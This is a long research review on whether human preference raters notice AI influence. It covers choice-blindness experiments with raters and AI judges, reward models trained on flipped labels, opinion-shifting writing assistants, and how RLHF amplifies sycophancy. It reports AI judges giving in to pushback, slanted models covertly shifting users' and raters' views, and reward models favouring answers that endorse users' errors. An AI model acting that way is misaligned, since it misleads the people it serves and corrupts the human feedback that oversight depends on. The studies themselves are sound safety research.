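*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to the task that raters perform. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of these ten cases, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B, so participants had to rely on memory.

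Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that passed without objection. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent even though each person saw four of them.

Two AI models coded the justifications and agreed on every one. They counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticising the displayed answer was not enough. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it misses participants who sensed that something was wrong and didn't mention it.

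Wu then had four AI models compare each justification with both answers, and checked their classifications by hand. Three more models reviewed the cases where participants seemed to have accepted the swap.

| What the participant wrote | Wu's name for it | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | Detected | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | Recall | 69 | 34.5% |
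| Reasons that fit the substituted answer | Accepted | 42 | 21.0% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer | Generic | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 accepted swaps are the closest parallel to the dark hair in the face experiment. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

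In the more common recall cases, participants gave reasons for the answer they had originally chosen. Wu interprets this as implicit memory of that choice, but the participants may not have reread the displayed answer. They had just read both answers and could have typed the reasons they already had in mind. If so, they failed to check the page but were not mistaken about their own preference. The generic cases ("Good response. I like it") are hard to interpret. Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but they clearly defended the answer they had not chosen in only 21%.

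Many of the choices were probably also close calls. Participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to remember which it was, or to object when the other appears in its place.

In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had not objected to any swap described what had happened. Together with the 11 who had objected during the task, they make up the 40% of participants who showed some awareness. Wu concludes that people can be aware of the manipulation and still miss individual swaps. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps at the time and chosen not to say so.

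### The same test on AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI judges might not solve the problem. Wu gave 200 pairs of answers to 15 models from eight providers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

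A model can do well on this test by rereading the conversation, which still contains its choice and its reasons. Wu therefore repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only the label of its choice in the model's first reply. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected the false attribution almost perfectly. Wu's abstract reports that removing the reasoning makes blindness surge to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the group.

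The models gave in far more often when someone disagreed with them. The message stated the model's choice correctly, then said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of this message, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Many of the same models had reliably corrected a false account of their choice, so this is sycophancy rather than a failure to find the original choice.

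The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also has no close equivalent in an ordinary rating pipeline, where the software can store an AI judge's verdict immediately and nobody then tells the judge that it said the opposite. The weakness under pressure matters more where a judge discusses its verdict with a person or another model before it becomes final.

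### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu's third experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, reversed the labels on a random share of them (10%, 20%, 30% or 50%), and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

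The test measured accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which it does so. Wu estimates that the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. Accuracy barely changed. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

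The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and someone then reverses a random share s of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes:

share favouring A = 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s

The table shows the score difference the formula would fit to these labels, next to the fall in accuracy Wu measured in the smaller model.

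| Labels reversed | Example: labels favouring A | Example: fitted score difference | Wu's smaller model: fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

In the example, reversing 20% of the labels cuts the score difference by more than half, but A still scores higher than B. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it would not change until half the labels were wrong. In practice, accuracy falls somewhat earlier because a reward model learns from limited data, and small differences are easier to get wrong.

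A reward model whose margin has halved can still put most answers in the right order, so a better sign of damage is how often the order changes. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. The figure rose to 20.4% with 30% reversed and 43.7% with 50%. Some of this disagreement would probably arise between any two training runs.

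Wu also tested whether bad labels lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Answers selected by a clean reward model scored 0.335 higher than randomly chosen ones, while those selected by a model trained on 50% reversed labels scored no higher. Wu points out that even this second model's own top scores rose as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first eight. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

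Errors did more harm when they fell on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Wu argues that choice blindness is most common on close calls, so it would cause the more harmful errors. The evidence for that comes from the AI judges, and the measure is doubtful. Wu classed a judge's preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, but a judge can disagree with a person and still have a strong preference.

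### Why missed swaps are not wrong labels

Wu's participants clicked on the answer they preferred before any swap took place, so a rating platform would have stored the correct label even if every participant had missed every swap. The human experiment and the reward-model experiment therefore do not show, even when taken together, that raters' failure to notice the swaps corrupts the labels.

A missed swap could produce a wrong label only if the platform stored the displayed answer instead of the rater's click, or if the rater relied on the false information in a later judgement. With the click already stored, participants who say nothing do not corrupt that label, whether or not they noticed the swap, though Wu argues that both groups produce the same corrupted signal. Wu chose the corruption rates of 10% to 50%, and the human experiment gives no estimate of the rate in real data.

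Random reversals also poorly represent an AI system's influence on its raters, because influenced raters would tend to err in the same direction, towards the system's habits or opinions. A reward model could fit such judgements with a large margin between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

Missing a swap also differs from missing a change of opinion. After a swap, the rater's preference may be unchanged, but the page shows a false record of their choice. The rater can contradict it by remembering one action from a few seconds ago. When a model gradually changes a rater's opinion, there is no false statement to contradict and no single moment to remember, which might make the change harder to notice. On the other hand, people usually have good reason to trust a computer's record of what they clicked, and a rater whose opinion is changing sees no such record of an unchanged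 opinion. The 9% in Wu's experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how many raters would notice that a model had changed their views.

### From a swapped choice to a changed preference

Some experiments connect the two by measuring people's preferences again after a swap. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from all the same pairs of faces again. Participants chose the face they had originally chosen in 93.3% of cases when there had been no swap, and in 56.6% when there had been one. At the end, they rated each face on its own, and they rated the faces they had originally rejected higher if they had been led to believe they had chosen them.

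The swaps occurred at random, so they must have caused the difference, but the mechanism is less certain. A swap gives people more time to look at the face they rejected, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. Johansson and colleagues tested this by openly handing another group some of the faces they had rejected and asking them to look for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice in 78.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they preferred. In a group of 20, this 10-point gap could be due to chance. The gap was about 22 points in a parallel group with swaps. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the effect, although the researchers rule it out as the mechanism.

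Johansson and colleagues suggest that people infer what they like from what they believe they chose. This could affect raters even if nobody swaps their choices. Someone who prefers A may pick B through random variation, and then come to prefer B because they picked it. The same might happen to a rater who clicks the wrong answer and has to write a justification for it. But these accidents wouldn't favour any particular kind of answer, so they would probably make raters less consistent without moving their views towards the model's.

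For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people in Malmö and Lund before the 2010 Swedish election how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly replaced an average of 6.8 answers each, so that the form supported the other side. Participants explained about four of the replaced answers each, and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original voting intention or, if they had been undecided, their original answers.

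When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved 15.9 millimetres towards the false result on a 100-millimetre line. Among 47 people whose forms the experimenter had left alone, it had moved 1.7 millimetres. One in ten of the manipulated group went from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. Participants had also argued for policies they opposed and then seen a score that seemed to prove they supported the other side, so we can't tell how much the false answers alone would have changed their voting intention.

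Later results are mixed. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about survey answers made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) as evidence against a lasting effect of swaps on preferences in general.

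Where the effect occurs, it is a good example of an induced shift that people would be unlikely to report, because a participant who believes the false record thinks they preferred this face, or this policy, from the start. Nobody has tested whether this happens with chatbot answers. Wu's participants never saw the same pair twice, and adding a second round with the same pairs would be a simple way to find out.

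### The defence of introspection

Critics have objected to both the stockings experiment and the face swaps, and some of the objections are strong. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had asked shoppers about something the shoppers could not have observed. Each shopper chose once from one row, and the effect of position appears only when a researcher compares many shoppers' choices. A shopper may have described their own thoughts accurately without knowing about this effect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings experiment, similarly argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to tell us about.

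Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that in some of their other experiments the hidden influence was probably only one of several causes, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more. And they accepted that people might do better with coaching, or if interrupted in the middle of a judgement.

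A rater asked how much a model changed their view is in much the same position as the shopper. Even perfect attention to their own thoughts would not reveal the view they would have held without the model. But the rater might accurately report which argument they found convincing, or that they were bored and picked the longer answer. On this view, developers should ask raters what they thought while judging, and use a comparison group to measure the model's influence.

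Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to improve people's introspection. They repeated the face swaps, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for these choices. Raters may therefore be able to notice much more than they usually do. The method would be too slow for the thousands of comparisons in a typical dataset, though a developer could interview raters about a small sample. Describing a choice at length may also simply make it easier to remember, which would help a rater catch a swap but not necessarily notice a change of opinion over several weeks.

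Grassi and colleagues asked whether people who say nothing about a swap have missed it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 pairs, and a computer later displayed the wrong photograph eight times. Participants mentioned 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

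Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after a correct photograph, even when the participant then explained the false choice without complaint. Some participants said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. Nine of the ten who never spoke up thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

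The results were weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the original experiment. Twenty-three people mentioned 59.8% of the swaps, but later identified only 29% of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence of noticing, but a pupil can react to something a person is not aware of. The memory test is better evidence, although participants took it after learning about the trick and may have worked out some answers rather than remembered them.

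Wu's annotators let 182 swaps pass. They noticed about 54 of those if they were like the people who judged faces, or about 152 if they were like the people who judged colour photographs. The lower figure seems more likely, because 30 of Wu's 50 participants showed no awareness of the swaps even in the questionnaire afterwards, whereas everyone in the colour-photograph experiment, after learning about the trick, said they had noticed it.

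The difference between missing a swap and noticing it but keeping quiet matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether raters can report being influenced, though Wu considers it immaterial because a platform collects only labels. Raters who missed the swap can't report it. Those who noticed may have assumed it was part of the job or worried that they would lose work if they complained. They might speak up if the page had a button for reporting swaps and the developer promised that using it would not affect their pay.

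Perhaps the most encouraging evidence comes from Morris and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They had people make many choices between options that differed in several respects, and inferred from those choices how much weight each person gave each consideration. People's own accounts of these weights were fairly accurate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the stockings experiment, because these were considerations people knew they were weighing, unlike the position of an item on a table.

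A rater may likewise be able to say that they care more about accuracy than friendliness but have no idea how much an answer's length sways them. A developer could ask raters in the first week and again in the sixth how much weight they give each quality. A change in their answers would reveal a change in standards, even among raters who believed theirs had stayed the same. The developer would still need a comparison group to tell whether the model had caused the change.

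## Writers whose opinions followed a biased autocomplete

Experiments on AI writing assistants include the comparison group that a developer would need. Researchers randomly assign some people an assistant that favours one side of an issue, then compare their opinions with those of people who wrote without it. They also ask the assisted writers what they noticed. The assistants work like email autocomplete. When the writer pauses, grey text appears after the cursor, and the writer can press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

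### Arguing about social media with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first such experiment on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a reply of at least five sentences to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Of the complete sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

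Another 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Each assistant made writers about twice as likely to argue its side. Convenience explains part of this, since the assistants had more effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect persisted among those who took four to six minutes, and the assisted writers typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

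In a survey after the task, 35% of the unaided writers said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant suggested text in favour of it. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction.

Few of the assisted writers reported a slant or an influence. The table splits their answers by whether they shared the model's view.

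| Answer about the assistant | Writers who shared the model's view | Writers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" | 10% | 30% |
| Agreed that it "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" | 34% | about 20% |

More than half of the writers who disagreed with the model still called its suggestions balanced, and only 15% of them said it lacked knowledge or expertise. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the model's opinion and its influence.

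### What the answers measure

When writers say whether suggestions are balanced, they are judging the text and not their own minds. A writer who saw the slant could also sincerely agree with the wording, because one-sided suggestions can still seem reasonable. One participant interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong".

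The question about inspiration comes closer to measuring source awareness, since it names the assistant as a possible cause. But a writer could agree that the assistant inspired them because it gave them a good argument for an opinion they already held. This may be why people who shared the model's view agreed more often. Neither question asks whether the writer's opinion changed or in which direction, so the answers don't measure change awareness.

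They also don't show that most people overlooked a change in their own opinion. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by 10 percentage points, which could happen if only one writer in ten changed their answer. In that case, most of those who denied an influence were right that their opinion hadn't changed, even if the assistant had influenced their essay. Checking this would require comparing what each person said about the assistant's influence with the change in that person's opinion. The researchers didn't record opinions before the writing task because they worried that people who stated a view first would feel committed to it. The experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because the unaided writers had no assistant to report on and no group used an unslanted one.

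To sort writers into the table's two columns, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the discussion. This question is the nearest thing to a test of whether writers noticed their opinions change. Random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions nearly equal, yet the treatment shifted recalled opinions by 14% of a standard deviation and present opinions by about 20%. If these figures are comparable, people misremembered roughly two-thirds of the change as part of their earlier opinion and would have reported only the remaining third as a change. The students who read about spanking remembered a similarly small part of their change, about a quarter. The 14% is uncertain, though, because each group had only some 500 people.

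This error also makes the table less accurate. If the assistant converts a critic of social media to its favourable view and the critic then remembers having always held it, the researchers would count that person among those who agreed with the assistant from the start.

### Watching the session again

Bhat and colleagues gave 19 people a similar assistant and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They played back each writing session, pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. Some participants recognised a change. One said they had "deviated from my original neutral stance" but was comfortable with this because they could have undone any suggestion. Another said a suggestion had "kinda convinced me that the cons are more". A third said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions.

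These interviews don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that writers did not notice the AI's influence. The replay may have helped people notice, or the interviewers' questions may have suggested the idea. Nineteen interviews are also too few to show how common such awareness is.

Most participants felt in control because they could reject or edit the suggestions, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues examined the influence of these suggestions in the records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with people around the world. The odds that a writer would address a topic in words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high after a suggestion on that topic. Part of that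 link may reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun. The difference between the two groups is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

### Opinions recorded weeks before

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Their two experiments, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), had 2,582 participants in all.

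In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 as they wrote, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing on their own. On a five-point scale, people with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote unaided. The autocomplete shifted opinions more than the list did, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

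About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is not randomised. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the model's position than average, which would make their shift towards it more convincing.

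In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions, now generated by GPT-4, were liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its suggestions, while the control group's did not change.

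Roughly three-quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. These questions closely resemble those from 2023 and have the same limits. A better test would use the writers' earlier opinions to check whether those who denied an influence had moved as far as those who acknowledged one. This would work better for comparing groups than for judging individuals, whose opinions also change for other reasons.

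Group averages can reveal a slant that few individuals would report. In the eight-week covert experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found that targeted participants rated the chatbot 0.120 standard deviations more biased than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. The difference in perceived bias is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, far too small to tell whether any one person was influenced. But a developer could compare the average bias ratings from groups of raters who read different models' responses.

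### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others afterwards, as a developer might. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

Accounts of what participants read differ. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News mentions a disclaimer like the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people the AI was going to be, or had been, biased. The experiment may also have missed a modest reduction, since its 1,097 participants were split across four topics and several conditions. It is also harder for a debriefing to work than a warning, because people can correct for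 an influence only if they can tell how far it has moved them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had more success with warnings given before a conversation. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

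Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning. Another group read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as definitive sources. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did.

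One explanation is that people who read a partisan warning learn which claims to resist and why. The transcripts fit this explanation, since people who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more and showed little sign of disengaging. With only a general notice about bias, readers have to find the bias themselves, which most of the autocomplete users failed to do.

But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning can be effective. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in opinion by about half, though the reductions were small in absolute terms.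 On 100-point scales, the general warning reduced the change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result fell just short of conventional significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue. The combined warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the general warning alone.

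So people don't seem to need to know the direction of a bias to resist it. Whether the warning mentions a motive may matter more. A disclaimer about mistakes, or about bias that developers are trying to remove, describes an imperfect tool. Orchinik and Rand described a tool that someone may have set up to change the reader's mind, and the partisan warnings, especially the one about Altman, hint at something similar. Psychologists have long argued that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. But none of these experiments varied the motive alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

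The task may matter too. In a conversation, the argument visibly comes from someone else and the person can answer it, but autocomplete continues the writer's own sentence with a fragment. Several of Bhat and colleagues' participants said it broke their train of thought. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside the suggestions as people read them.

Warnings also have a drawback. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the expert view, so the people they warned kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A developer who warned raters this way might protect them from a model's slant but also make them slower to accept a correct answer they had initially disagreed with.

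Warned people also don't necessarily know how far their opinions have moved. Participants who read the stronger partisan warning rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and it had persuaded them less, so their average self-report matched the average effect. But the warning may have lowered those ratings directly, regardless of how much each person's opinion had changed.

### From writers to raters

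Most raters read answers and click, so they are more like the people who read a list of arguments than the people who wrote with autocomplete. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the same slanted text would sway raters less than writers. These assistants were also told to take a side, unlike most models under evaluation. But a rater may read far more of a model's text over a contract than these writers saw in a few minutes.

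How much the act of writing matters depends on why the opinions moved. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, as self-perception theory holds. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer a survey. This last effect could still influence a rater who only reads. Raters might also infer their preferences from their own clicks, as the experiments with swapped faces suggest.

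The assisted writers also came to think more like raters, who spend the whole working day evaluating text. According to Bhat and colleagues, writers stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and began asking whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly four-minute session. If the assistant had responded to the unaided writers' pauses in the same way, its suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, so the assisted writers probably spent at least half a minute just evaluating text.

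Raters who have to justify their choices resemble the writers even more. Some of Bhat and colleagues' participants accepted a general claim and then supported it with examples from their own lives. The researchers connect this with evidence that people find arguments more persuasive when they have produced or elaborated them themselves. A rater who explains why a slanted answer is better may likewise come up with support for its slant, although a justification can also contain criticism. Researchers could test whether justifying choices affects raters' opinions by asking only some raters for justifications and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards.

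Other raters edit answers until they are satisfied with them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Yet other people, who did not know how the paragraphs had been written, judged the writers of the AI-assisted ones to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

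These writers could compare the AI paragraph with their own, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone. In a follow-up with 669 people, telling writers that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred. When writers in the main study preferred the AI paragraph, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI paragraph may have expressed their existing opinion more clearly or changed their opinion. The study didn't measure opinions again afterwards, so we can't tell which.

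To a developer, an unedited answer would look like one the rater fully endorses. Röttger and colleagues found that most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But when the researchers selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to each writer's own position, the exaggeration fell by 54.6%, and the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and confident, which probably explains why writers preferred them less often. A model trained on such preferences could learn to exaggerate people's opinions while learning to write with the clarity and confidence they like.

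## People who judged repeatedly beside a biased algorithm

The autocomplete experiments gave each writer a short task, whereas a rater makes the same kind of judgement hundreds of times. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) came closer to a rater's session. Across their experiments, 1,401 people judged faces, moving dots or photographs repeatedly, often beside an algorithm with a known bias. This let the researchers measure how people's own judgements changed over a session. In one experiment, they also asked people how much each algorithm had influenced them.

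### From people to a network and back

The first experiment began with 50 people, who each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the participant then said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people called 53% of all the arrays more sad.

Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again sad. The network classified 65% of them as sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it got 96% right and had almost no bias, so the earlier bias came from the human labels.

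Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more beside the network, in six blocks of 50. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. The main result is that the share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

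Participants couldn't have produced this rise by copying, because they hadn't yet seen the network's answer. They had learned to see new arrays more the way the network classified them. When they worked alone, a slight lean towards "sad" had disappeared with practice. Beside the network, it came back and grew by about two percentage points per block, or one extra "sad" answer in every 50, which few people would notice.

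The experiment followed this loop only once, with different people at each stage. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so we can't tell how far the bias would grow with repeated retraining.

### Why noisy labels enlarge a small bias

Training pushes a network to match as many labels as it can. Suppose the pictures contained no usable information and 53% of the labels said "sad". A network that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Training would therefore favor always answering "sad", so labels 3 points above an even split would produce answers 50 points above it.

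If the pictures are informative, the network does better by relying on them, and the lean in the labels matters much less. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on labels with different amounts of noise. In the table, a lean is the number of percentage points by which "sad" answers exceed 50%.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
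|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, give a formula for a simplified case, in which the measured features of each class follow a bell curve and the classifier is the best possible one:

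share classified as sad = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(b + D/2) − p × Φ(b − D/2)

b = −ln(p/(1 − p)) / D

Here p is the share of "sad" labels, D is the distance between the average sad and the average happy example, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p at 0.53, the classifier predicts "sad" for 53.5% of examples when D is 2, 60% when D is 0.5 and 89% when D is 0.1. With p at 0.5, it predicts "sad" for half of them however hard the task is. This is already the best possible classifier, so removing the bias would make it match the labels less often.

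Preference labels can be very noisy too. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. But a reward model can represent a weak preference without exaggerating it, for example by representing a 53% preference as a score difference of 0.12.

The exaggeration can come in the next stage, when the model is trained to raise its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × score), where k is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer the first 53% of the time, the trained model gives the first answer 53% of the time when k is 1, 65% when k is 5, and 92% when k is 20.

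Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, the reward models on average scored answers that endorsed the user's mistake above answers that corrected it. Optimising for reward by picking the highest-scoring of several answers made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. One possible reason for the higher scores is that raters share the user's misconception. A model that had persuaded its raters of something false could therefore lead reward models to favour answers that endorse it.

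Collecting more labels wouldn't necessarily help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging tends to cancel errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors that persistently go in the same direction. They are writing about stressful working conditions and present no new data, but their argument also applies to raters who all read the same model's output. Because those raters would have shifted together, a developer who checks quality by looking for disagreement between them could miss the problem.

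### Human partners and human labels

To see whether the drift required an AI, Glickman and Sharot repeated the face experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the original group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones. They called 54.8% of the new arrays sad, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 53% in the answers they had studied. Another 50 people then judged arrays alongside this group's answers and showed no drift.

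The network might have had more influence either because of the answers it gave or because participants knew it was an AI. Two more groups of 50 made it possible to tell these explanations apart. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

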